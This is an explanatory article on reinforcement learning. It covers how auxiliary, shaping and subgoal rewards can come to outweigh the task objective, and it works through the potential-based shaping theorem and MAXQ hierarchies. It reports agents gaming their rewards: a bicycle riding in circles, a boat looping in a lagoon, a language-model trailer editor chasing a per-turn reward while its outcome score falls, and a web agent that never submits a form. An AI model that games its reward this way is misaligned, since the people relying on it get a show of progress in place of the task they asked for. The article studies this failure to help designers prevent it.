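# When auxiliary and subgoal rewards come to dominate the task objective in learned agents

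## Task rewards, auxiliary rewards and what dominance means

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn more points under scoring rules set by its designer. Researchers have used it to train game-playing programs, simulated robots and language models. In many tasks, the program rarely earns points for the task itself, perhaps only once at the end, so designers add smaller rewards for signs of progress. These often help, but sometimes the trained program collects the small rewards and neglects the task, as one did in 1998 when it learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles.

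### Agents, policies and returns

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent receives a state, such as its position in a maze, and picks an action, such as turning left. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, a number that is very often zero. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and the agent learns through small changes to the network's parameters. An episode is one run from a starting state to a terminal state, after which the agent receives no more reward.

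Learning algorithms do not maximise the next reward. They maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's (2025) overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning*, a final reward of 1 at γ = 0.99 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so an agent does slightly better by finishing sooner. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the episode ends at the next step. The average number of steps an agent has left, called its effective horizon, is then about 20 at γ = 0.95 and about 100 at γ = 0.99.

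A policy's value function gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows that policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

### Why designers add rewards

The task reward, also called the extrinsic reward, measures what the designer wants done. Its most natural form is sparse, giving 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Keeping Your Distance* that such a reward is easy to write down, since it takes only a criterion for success, but often hard to learn from in a practical amount of time. An agent that has never reached the goal has received only zeros, so its rewards don't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

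In *SpeechGym* (2026), a training environment for voice agents, the training method has the agent make several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When four attempts all fail, each scores 0, none beats the average, and the agent learns nothing from them. *SpeechGym* therefore adds 0.1 for every tool call that succeeds and subtracts 0.1 for every one that fails. The same four failures might then score 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, and the method can reinforce the two that are above the average.

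An auxiliary reward is any reward that a designer adds to help learning. The voice agent's 0.1 is a shaping reward, a hand-designed reward for progress. For tasks with a goal state, shaping rewards usually use the remaining distance to the goal, according to Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes for itself, typically for reaching states that are new to it or that it failed to predict. Designers can also divide the task into subgoals and reward each one. For example, *ELLA* (2021) adds a bonus whenever the agent completes a relevant low-level instruction on the way to completing a larger one.

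An auxiliary loss is a second training objective, such as reconstructing the input image, used to train the policy's network. Unlike an auxiliary reward, it doesn't change the reward the agent receives. *Work in Progress* (2020) defines an auxiliary task as one whose only purpose is to supply extra gradients, which are directions for adjusting the shared parameters. A reconstruction task supplies these gradients on every training sample, even while the task reward stays at zero.

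Training with an auxiliary reward then maximises a combined objective:

J(π) = J_task(π) + λ · J_aux(π)

Here J_task is the task return to expect from policy π, J_aux is the same sum for the auxiliary reward, and λ is the weight. An auxiliary loss enters the same way, as a term with its own λ in the training loss. (Some works, Yu and colleagues' survey among them, use weights of λ and 1 − λ. That changes the numbers and nothing else.)

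### Measuring dominance

Let π_λ be the policy trained with weight λ on the auxiliary signal, and π_0 the policy from comparable training without that signal. The signal dominates when π_λ's auxiliary score rises over training while its task return falls below π_0's. Both conditions are needed because the designer hoped for a rising auxiliary score, and a poor task return can have many causes.

An experiment from October 2026 meets both conditions. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a language model to edit film trailers, a task in which the model inspects footage and calls tools over many turns before delivering an edit. An outcome reward scored the finished edit. In one version, an AI judge also scored every turn, and this process reward was added with a fixed λ of 0.5. After 30 of the 50 training updates, the process reward was still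 rising while the outcome reward declined. On films held back from training, the model trained with both rewards scored 0.334, compared with 0.413 for a model trained on the outcome reward alone with the same tasks and number of updates. The model trained with both rewards ran out of budget in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% for the outcome-only model.

The untrained model scored 0.284. The fixed-weight training improved on that score, so it would not count as a failure if failure were defined relative to the untrained model. Related definitions in the literature differ in whether they specify a reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition from Laidlaw and colleagues that does, under which a proxy reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than a chosen reference policy. *A Definition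 of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) discusses a definition without a reference policy, based only on whether the proxy ever ranks a worse policy above a better one, and objects that this doesn't establish whether the policy produced by training is any good.

The natural baseline for an auxiliary signal is the same training without it, since the designer could always have left it out. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) evaluates novelty bonuses against an agent trained on the task reward alone. A stricter standard would be the best task return any policy could achieve, but this is unknown in most environments.

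Defining dominance by comparison with training on the task reward alone has two consequences. First, whether an auxiliary reward dominates depends on the combination of signal, weight and task. On the longest of Zhao and colleagues' four types of editing task, the same fixed-weight process reward raised the score from 0.201 to 0.239. Second, where training on the task reward alone makes no progress, an agent that pursues only its bonus has lost no task performance, so the bonus has failed to help but does not count as dominant.

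Dominance is also distinct from a task reward that is itself wrong. Murphy illustrates a wrong task reward with the well-known thought experiment about an agent that is rewarded for making paper clips and turns the whole world into a paper-clip factory. That agent has no auxiliary reward and does exactly what its task reward encourages. Murphy's footballer, by contrast, gets a small extra reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of playing to win. Removing the extra reward fixes the footballer's problem, but the paper-clip maker's problem is in the task reward itself. The test for dominance is less clear when the task reward is partly another model's opinion, as it is for some of the trailer edits, because a falling outcome score is then only as reliable as that model's judgement.

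### Four routes to the same result

An auxiliary reward can dominate most directly by changing which policy is optimal. Chen and colleagues show formally that the policy that maximises J_task + λJ_aux need not be one that maximises J_task. When it isn't, even a perfect learner goes wrong, and more training only makes the error more reliable. Some auxiliary rewards don't carry this risk. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for the software around a language model, relies on a 1999 theorem about shaping rewards of one particular form. These rewards shift every policy's total by the same constant, so they don't change how the policies rank. Bonuses for chosen patterns of action don't have this guarantee.

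An auxiliary reward can also keep an agent from finding the best policy even when it doesn't change which policy is best. Trott and colleagues gave a simulated agent in a maze a reward of 1 if it ended the episode at the goal, and otherwise a penalty equal to its remaining distance from the goal. Reaching the goal still earns the highest reward. But a route through a maze may lead away from the goal before it leads towards it, and every small policy change that takes the agent farther away lowers its reward. Trained with a standard algorithm, the agent consistently learned to exploit a corridor at the top of the maze and never reached the goal.

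*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) derives a similar stall for the policy-gradient methods used on language models. Suppose a poor answer gets a proxy reward above the model's current average but below that of the best answer. Maximising the proxy would still lead to the best answer eventually, but the policy can first linger around the poor one, which slows the rise in true reward.

Giving an auxiliary reward a smaller weight does not always stop it from dominating. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained language models on several rewards at once and found that when one objective is much easier than the rest, the model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights. Making the weights very unequal corrected this in some cases but not in others.

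In practice, a changed optimum and a stall are hard to tell apart. Chen and colleagues built a small grid world with a task reward at the top and a corridor of objects along the bottom. The objects moved to new random positions in every episode, so the novelty bonus for seeing them never wore off. The agent with the bonus earned less task reward than the agent without it. The corridor may have been worth more under the combined objective, or it may only have been easier to find. They describe the problem both as a bias in the objective and as a local maximum, and the learning curves are consistent with both.

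Auxiliary losses lead to dominance by competition inside the network. Let g_task and g_aux be the gradients of the two losses with respect to the shared parameters. A small training step of size η changes the task loss by about

−η(|g_task|² + λ g_task · g_aux)

The auxiliary loss speeds up learning on the task if the two gradients point in broadly similar directions. If they point in opposing directions and λ is large enough, the bracket turns negative and the step makes the agent worse at its task. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) stress in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* that this relation can change during training, so a loss that helped early on may later hurt. They use the angle between the two gradients to detect when this happens.

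The last route needs no auxiliary reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment in which an agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In tests where keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agent still went out of its way to gather all of them before opening the last chest. This case stretches the definition of dominance because there is no λ to set to zero. The "auxiliary score" has to be the number of keys collected, and the fair comparison is with an agent trained where keys are plentiful.

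### How large a weight is too large

A changed optimum is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose a task pays 10 on the tenth step, and that finishing it ends the episode. An auxiliary reward pays λ on every step while the episode lasts. The agent can finish on time, or it can wander for ever. The returns are

finish: 10γ⁹ + λ(1 − γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ)

wander: λ/(1 − γ)

Both courses collect the first ten auxiliary payments, so these cancel. What remains is 10γ⁹ on one side and λγ¹⁰/(1 − γ), the value of all auxiliary payments from the eleventh step onwards, on the other. Wandering is better when

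λ > 10(1 − γ)/γ

At γ = 0.95 the threshold is 10 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.53. At γ = 0.99 it is 10 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.10. A weight of λ = 0.5 is therefore below the threshold at γ = 0.95, where finishing returns 6.3 + 4.0 = 10.3 and wandering returns 10. The same weight is above the threshold at γ = 0.99, where finishing returns 9.1 + 4.8 = 13.9 and wandering returns 50, because the longer horizon alone makes the small rewards worth more in total than the large one.

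The conflict depends just as much on the episode ending when the agent succeeds, because that stops the auxiliary reward. If the episode and the auxiliary reward continued after the task was done, finishing would be worth 10γ⁹ more than wandering at every λ, and there would be no conflict. A time limit on wandering weakens the conflict because it stops the auxiliary reward for wandering too. The table gives the λ above which wandering until the limit is worth more than finishing on the tenth step.

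| Wandering stops | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| after 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| after 20 steps | 1.31 | 1.06 |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on training language models, describes the same pattern in a web agent that earned a separate reward for each step. The agent "fills fields forever" and "never submits" the form, which is the only action that would have ended the rewards.

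A time limit does not remove the incentive to delay if the agent can still finish just before the limit. Delaying success by one step loses a fraction 1 − γ of the final 10 but gains one more discounted reward of λ, so delay is worthwhile once λ exceeds the earlier threshold of 10(1 − γ)/γ, however short the limit. The best policy is then to finish at the last possible step, and an agent that misjudges this gets no task reward. The behavior of Zhao and colleagues' trailer editor, which kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to an edit, looks similar. The calculation does not apply directly, however, because the editor's process reward counted only relative to other attempts at the same turn.

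## The circling bicycle of 1998 and the theorem on shaping rewards

The bicycle that rode in circles came from a two-stage project at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes the first stage, in which the agent only had to keep a simulated bicycle upright. At each step it received the bicycle's lean, how that lean was changing, and the angle and speed of the handlebars. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift the rider's weight. The only feedback was a penalty for falling over. None of the first 151 rides got farther than 7 metres, and the average agent fell about 500 times before it could balance for 1,000 seconds.

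In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) then gave the agent a goal 1,000 metres away. An untrained agent would not reach such a goal by luck, so they added a reward for riding towards it, but no penalty for riding away. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account, in which the agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

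The agent earned reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the other half. If the reward was proportional to the distance gained, one lap of a circle with a 50-metre radius earned the reward for 100 metres of progress. Ten laps earned as much as riding all the way to the goal, and the agent could keep circling to earn more. Later agents in the same study did reach the goal.

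Parr (2024), in the lecture notes *Shaping*, instead attributes the circling to an extra reward for balancing. This reward accumulates for as long as the bicycle stays upright, while a turn towards the goal risks a fall. That could also produce circles, but Randløv and Alstrøm's description suggests that the agent circled because it was not penalized for riding away from the goal.

Parr's other example is a soccer robot that "vibrates" against the ball and never tries to score, much like Murphy's footballer. Parr gives no figures for it. The mechanism is the same as with the bicycle, since the robot is rewarded for each touch and not penalized for backing off to touch the ball again.

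### Boats, shields and bricks

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course, but not directly for progressing around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on those points. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

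Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, classify the points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. That fits if the task is to finish the race, as people understand it. But the points were the agent's only reward, so there was no separate reward for finishing that they could have outweighed. The boat is therefore a borderline case between an auxiliary reward dominating the task reward and the task reward itself being wrong. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected AI behavior, think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the course had lacked a lagoon or if its targets had been laid out slightly differently.

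Their collection includes a very similar case from the strategy game StarCraft II. Agents in small battles earned reward for damaging enemy units' health or shields. One faction's shields grow back, and against that faction the agents stopped finishing off weakened enemies and let the shields recover so that they could damage the shields again.

Dharna and colleagues also report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack stayed in the early levels and killed monsters for points. Winning requires fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon, which happens so rarely that agents rewarded only for winning would have learned nothing. The agents rewarded with points didn't reach the amulet either, but this is not dominance by the previous section's test, because they had no task performance to lose.

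Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, show how a designer arrives at such rewards. They gave a simulated robot arm 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm did not learn the task from a reward of 1 for stacked bricks alone. With an added 0.25 for lifting the brick, it slowly learned to grasp. A further 0.125 for reaching the brick made it learn to grasp much faster, but it still did not learn to stack. It did so only when they also added two rewards that rose smoothly, one as the fingers approached the first brick and the other, between 0.25 and 0.5, as the held brick approached the second.

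Several versions failed. In one, the arm learned a grip that earned the grasping reward but was useless for stacking. In another, the reward measured height from the wrong point on the brick, so the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which a flip puts on top. In a third, the arm held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began.

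The arm may have refused to let go even though a better policy existed. With the published values, holding the brick in place earns at most 0.5 per step and a finished stack earns 1. If letting go means ten steps without reward, the arm loses at most 5 and then gains at least 0.5 on every later step. It recovers the loss within ten more steps, and from then on its total is higher than if it had kept holding. Popov and colleagues may have been using other values when they saw the failure. If not, the arm was stuck on a worse policy because letting go lowered its reward at first.

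### A loop that pays and a loop that doesn't

Klassen reduces the bicycle problem to four places in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. Each step between places gives a reward of −1, and the step from the fourth place into the goal gives 100. Rewards are not discounted. A designer who wants the agent to move right might add 3 to the reward for every rightward step between places. A step right then gives 2 and a step left still gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes back and forth.

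The alternative is to give each place a number, called its potential, and add the change in potential to the agent's reward at every step. Klassen uses 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four places and 9 for the goal. A rightward step between places still adds 3, but a leftward step now subtracts 3.

| | No shaping | +3 for each step right | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step right | −1 | +2 | +2 |
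| One step left | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Right and back again | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| To the goal with ten back-and-forth detours | 77 | 116 | 86 |

Every detour raises the total under the plain bonus, and an agent that never reaches the goal can earn more than any agent that does. With the potential, a detour reduces the total by exactly as much as it would without shaping. Both totals in the last column are 9 higher than in the first, so the ranking of the two routes is unchanged.

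A lower discount factor can hide the fault in the plain bonus. At γ = 0.99, riding back and forth forever returns about 51 and riding straight to the goal returns about 103, so the bonus does no harm. At γ = 0.999, the returns are about 501 and 106. A designer who tested the bonus at 0.99 and then trained at 0.999 would miss the fault and end up with a bicycle that circles.

### The theorem and its proof

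Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the second method is safe in general and traced some well-known reward "bugs" to shaping that lacked this form. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state. For a step from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem states that adding F to the task reward leaves the optimal policies exactly as they were. To see why, add up the shaping rewards over three steps, discounting each as the return does and writing Φ₀ for the potential of the starting state, Φ₁ for that of the next, and so on:

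(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. The discounted shaping rewards over T steps therefore sum to γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀. The first term shrinks to zero as T grows if the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. It is exactly zero if the episode ends in a terminal state with potential zero. In both cases the shaping rewards total −Φ₀, whatever the agent does. Every policy's return from a given starting state changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal for the same reason.

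The proof holds for any Φ, even a poorly chosen one, and for any weight λ, because multiplying a potential by λ gives another potential. There are therefore no weight thresholds like those in the previous section.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that no other change to the reward is safe in every environment, apart from rescaling all rewards by a positive factor. Without discounting, Φ(s) can be defined as the total shaping reward an agent collects on the way from a fixed reference state to s. If every route to s gives the same total, then Φ is well defined and the shaping reward for each step is the change in Φ, so the shaping is potential-based. If the shaping is not potential-based, there must be two routes with the same start and end but different totals, say 5 and 3. One can then build an environment where the task reward favours the second route by 1, but adding the shaping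 reward makes the first route better by 1.

This converse rules out a guarantee across all environments. A plain bonus may well be harmless in a particular one, as the +3 bonus was at γ = 0.99, but the designer cannot assume this without checking.

### Finding a potential

The ideal potential is the optimal value function. The shaping reward then contains all the information about the future that the agent would otherwise have to learn, so an agent that looks only one step ahead picks the right action. But computing that function means solving the task, so in practice designers use a rough estimate.

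For a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80 per cent of the time, Klassen estimates a square's value as the negative of its distance to the goal divided by 0.8. For a square 18 squares from the goal, the estimate is −22.5.

A task with subgoals needs a count. In Klassen's second grid, from the experiments of Ng and colleagues, the agent must pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal, which makes five stages. The potential is

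Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of stages completed and t is an estimate of the steps the whole task takes. The 0.5 reflects a guess that the agent is halfway through its current stage. Each flag raises the potential by t/5, so if t is 40, a flag is worth 8. The count has to be part of the state. Otherwise the agent's reward for a flag would depend on something other than where it came from and where it arrived, and the cancellation would fail.

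The same method might fix the earlier cases. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal, and for the StarCraft agents, minus the enemy's combined health and shields. When a shield grew back, the agents would then lose the reward they had earned for damaging it. For the boat, Φ could rise along the course, but the boat would also need a reward for finishing, because shaping preserves the task reward's ranking of policies, and with no task reward all policies are equally good.

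The original theorem doesn't cover some bonuses. A novelty bonus, for example, depends on what the agent has seen before as well as on its current state, so later work had to extend the theorem to include it.

### When the episode ends

The proof needed the last potential to vanish, and in tasks with a definite end this is easy to get wrong. Suppose an agent can leave a building by exit A, which pays 10, or exit B, which pays 8, and that the designer's potential is 0 at A and 5 at B. Ignoring discounting, the total at A is 10 − Φ₀ and the total at B is 13 − Φ₀. The shaping has the correct form at every step and has still reversed the ranking. Grześ made this point in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2017): a potential other than zero at the end of an episode breaks the guarantee. Klassen's slides state the same condition for undiscounted tasks. (In the four-place example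 the goal had potential 9, but that did no harm because every finished ride ended there.)

The remedy is to set Φ to zero in every terminal state, including the bad ones. Suppose a bicycle's potential is minus its distance to the goal, and it starts 10 metres away and falls over 4 metres short. It has received 6 for its progress. If the fall ends the episode at potential zero, the last step adds another 4. Although that 4 can look like a reward for falling, a bicycle that reaches the goal also receives 10 in total, so the shaping favours neither outcome and only the task reward distinguishes them.

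If a designer removes the prize by leaving the potential at −4, the total shaping reward depends on where the ride ends. Up to a constant, this total is the distance penalty from Trott and colleagues' maze. That penalty left the best policy in the maze unchanged only because it was smallest for episodes that ended at the goal.

### Shaping as a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives a simpler description of what a potential does. Many learning algorithms keep a table of Q-values, where Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step, the algorithm computes a new estimate from the reward and the next state, then moves the old estimate a fraction of the way towards it.

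Wiewiora compares two learners. The first starts from some table Q and receives shaping rewards. The second receives none, but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s, so that Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Φ(s). Given the same experience, with r as the task reward for the step, their errors are

first: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

second: r + γ max Q′(s′, ·) − Q′(s, a)

Substituting Q + Φ for Q′ in the second line gives the first line. Both learners therefore make the same correction, so their tables still differ by exactly Φ, and the same holds at every later step. Since Φ(s) adds the same amount to every action's value in a state, it doesn't change which action has the highest value. The two learners behave identically under any action-selection rule that depends only on differences between Q-values, as almost all rules in use do. Wiewiora proves this for Q-learning and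 says it extends to related methods, including Sarsa, the family that Randløv and Alstrøm used.

Potential-based shaping is thus a first guess about the value of each state, which experience then corrects. This explains why it can't permanently outweigh the task, and why it may not help. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that when an agent must reach a goal and its initial values are too low, the number of steps it needs to first get there may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The growth is only polynomial if the initial values are too high and actions have predictable effects. A pessimistic potential can therefore make learning much slower without changing the optimal policy.

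The stacking arm shows how a problem can remain after the correction. Suppose a held brick has a potential of 0.25, a released but unstacked brick 0, and a finished stack 1. The agent no longer earns a reward at every step for holding the brick, so it gains nothing by holding it forever. But it still receives an immediate penalty of 0.25 for letting go, and an agent that has never completed a stack has only experienced that penalty.

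### A running robot as a test

Sources disagree about how closely practice followed the theorem. Parr tells students that everybody changed how they do shaping after the 1999 paper. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, write that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used direct rewards, which an agent receives for being in a good state rather than for getting to a better one. They cite several walking robots trained this way, and their account is the better supported one for robotics.

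Jeon and colleagues also ran the comparison themselves, on a simulated MIT humanoid robot that had to run at commanded speeds and turning rates. The baseline reward covered speed and turning and penalised jerky movement, excessive force and falling. They then added three shaping terms, for an upright body, a body height of 0.60 metres and symmetrical legs, either as direct rewards or as potentials. They trained each version ten times and compared the results on the baseline reward alone.

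All three versions learned to run about equally well. The potential-based agents ended slightly ahead and learned slightly faster, though the speedup was much smaller than earlier studies had found on simple problems such as grid worlds. Their results also varied less, with a variance of 0.946 between the ten runs, compared with 1.905 for direct rewards and 2.025 for no shaping.

The agents with direct rewards quickly pushed their shaping terms close to the maximum and finished with a slightly lower baseline return than the agents without shaping. This is a mild form of dominance by the definition in the previous section. The designer was not clearly worse off, though, because the baseline reward did not capture everything that makes a good run. The agents without shaping ran with their legs turned inward and often failed in fast turns, and both kinds of shaping fixed this.

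Potential-based and direct shaping rewards differed most when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. The potential-based agents changed little. With large direct weights, the agents gave up baseline return to satisfy the shaping term, especially the one for staying upright, since a running body naturally leans and sways. However, the potential-based terms controlled the shaped behaviour less precisely. With the height term as a direct reward, the robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the specified 0.60, while with the potential-based term it ran at 0.639. A designer who needs the robot to run at 0.60 metres has to include that height in the task reward.

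The theorem's shaping reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), but Jeon and colleagues found that this discounted form made training unstable. They used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, while the agent still discounted future rewards at 0.99. The instability arises because the discounted form penalizes small improvements. If an improvement raises the potential from 1 to 1.005, for example, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 1.005 − 1, or about −0.005. At 100 control steps per second, most improvements are this small. The penalties cancel over a whole episode, but an agent that learns from short stretches of experience may not capture this cancellation.

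Without the γ, the guarantee no longer holds. The discounted sum of Φ(s′) − Φ(s) equals the usual −Φ₀ plus a direct reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step. At γ = 0.99, this direct reward has a hundredth of the potential's weight. The tuned weight for staying upright was 5 in the direct version and 1 in the potential version, so the direct reward left in the potential version had a weight of only 0.01, or 0.1 at ten times the tuned weight. This is probably a large part of why the potential version tolerated such large weights.

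### Doing without the guarantee

Other teams have tried to avoid shaping rewards instead of correcting them. Popov and colleagues proposed starting some episodes with the brick already in the robot's hand, so that the arm could come across the stacking reward by chance. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, kept the sparse reward for block stacking and supplied demonstrations, which made learning about ten times faster on simulated robot tasks. Both methods help the agent find the task reward without adding anything that could compete with it, though someone has to provide the starting states or demonstrations.

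Potential-based shaping is still in use in 2026, for instance in *HarnessMDP*, the controller for language-model software from the previous section, but so are hand-tuned bonuses. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) complain that researchers waste much effort and computing time balancing task rewards against heuristic ones, their term for rewards that encode a person's ideas about how to do the task. The conference version of their paper describes keeping the optimal policy unchanged as the established way of using such rewards, and they propose replacing it with a constraint on policy improvement. Such a constraint applies to the policies an agent has while it is still learning, whereas the 1999 theorem concerns the best policy it could eventually find.

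## Subtasks with rewards of their own, from MAXQ to goal-conditioned policies

Shaping adds a second reward to the task reward, so an agent trained on the sum still gains from doing the task. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the agent into a higher-level policy that chooses subtasks and lower-level policies that carry them out. It usually rewards each lower-level policy for finishing its own subtask, so that policy may receive little or none of the task reward.

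Designers accept this for much the same reason that they use shaping: agents often learn basic skills poorly from the task reward alone. In *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) used a simulated four-legged robot to test option-critic, a method in which the lower-level policies learn from the task reward alone. No version of it performed reasonably, and they think this was mainly because the task reward made it hard to learn to walk.

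The drawback is that a lower-level policy's return includes only the rewards received before its subtask ends. If the policy finishes quickly but leaves the robot in a position where later subtasks earn less reward, its own return doesn't reflect that loss.

### The two-room robot

Dietterich (1999), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, gave the first full treatment of this problem, which he says earlier researchers had not noticed. In MAXQ, a programmer divides the task into subtasks and the agent learns a policy for each. In one example, a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid must fetch a passenger and deliver them, with a reward of −1 per action and +20 for the delivery. Fetching and delivering share a navigation subtask. Its policy can ignore whether anyone is in the taxi, so the agent only has to learn the way to each location once.

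Each subtask has a set of permitted actions, a stopping condition and a pseudo-reward for each state in which it can stop. Dietterich typically used 0 for the states he wanted and a large penalty, such as −100, for the others. A subtask's policy learns to maximise the task rewards it collects before stopping plus the pseudo-reward at the end.

The pseudo-reward has no effect outside its own subtask. When subtask i considers calling subtask a in state s, it uses the value

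Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

where V is the task reward to expect while a runs, and C is the task reward to expect from then until i finishes. In one taxi position, fetching the passenger costs 2 steps and delivering them afterwards earns 20 − 8 = 12, so the value of fetching is 10. The −100 that taught a subtask where not to stop doesn't appear in this sum. If it did, the level above might avoid a useful subtask because of a penalty that has nothing to do with the task.

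This protects the higher level's estimates, but the subtask's own policy can still be bad for the task. Dietterich shows this with a robot that starts in the left of two rooms and must reach a goal in the right one, with a reward of −1 per step. Two doors connect the rooms. The goal is 2 steps from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. A subtask called Exit ends when the robot reaches either door, with a pseudo-reward of 0 at both. Suppose the robot starts 4 steps from the upper door and 2 from the lower one.

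| | Upper door | Lower door |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the door | 4 | 2 |
| Steps from the door to the goal | 2 | 6 |
| Steps in total | 6 | 8 |
| Exit's return with pseudo-rewards of 0 and 0 | −4 | −2 |
| Exit's return with pseudo-rewards of −2 and −6 | −6 | −8 |

The Exit subtask learns to take the lower door, so the robot needs 8 steps instead of 6. More training doesn't help, because the lower door is the quickest way out of the room.

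Dietterich distinguishes two standards here. A hierarchically optimal policy has the highest task return of all policies that the given hierarchy allows. In a recursively optimal policy, each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask's own rewards, given the policies of the subtasks below it. Leaving by the upper door is hierarchically optimal, while leaving by the lower door is only recursively optimal. Dietterich proves that his learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy, so the robot learns the longer route reliably. (Even a hierarchically optimal policy can fall short of the best policy overall, if the hierarchy rules that one out.)

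The remedy in the last row of the table is to set the pseudo-reward at each door to the return from that door onwards, so that Exit prefers the upper door. That return is also the ideal potential in reward shaping, and it is just as hard to obtain. Dietterich describes a 1995 algorithm by Dean and Lin that starts from guesses at these returns and corrects them until the policy is hierarchically optimal. But it has to solve the hierarchical problem repeatedly, which isn't always faster than solving the undivided task.

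The remedy also ties Exit to one goal. If someone moves the goal next to the lower door, the values −2 and −6 send the robot the wrong way. With zeros at both doors, Exit remains a usable way of leaving the room wherever the robot has to go next. Dietterich settled for recursive optimality because it lets an agent learn such a subtask without knowing its context, then reuse it elsewhere. He also suggests a compromise. The programmer defines several copies of a subtask with different pseudo-rewards, and the level above learns which to call. With one copy per door, the higher level would compare 4 + 2 steps with 2 + 6 and choose correctly, but the agent would have to learn a second policy.

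A badly chosen stopping condition can do much more harm than adding two steps. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the right-hand room counts as complete when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. Just inside the upper door, the goal is 2 steps away and the door is 1 step back, so the best policy for the subtask is to leave. Exit then brings the robot back in, and the two subtasks alternate forever. Both keep succeeding while the task return falls without limit, much as the 1998 bicycle kept earning its progress reward without net progress. A pseudo-reward of −100 for leaving prevents the loop, because leaving then returns −101 and walking to the goal returns −2. Dietterich reports that such mistakes were easy to make in his experiments and can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

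### Managers and workers

MAXQ needs a programmer to list the subtasks. Feudal reinforcement learning, which Dayan and Hinton proposed in 1993, lets the agent choose them. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, describes the method as having a manager that sets subgoals to maximise the task reward and a worker that learns to reach them by ordinary reinforcement learning. In current versions, the worker is a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the subgoal as an input and so can pursue many different ones.

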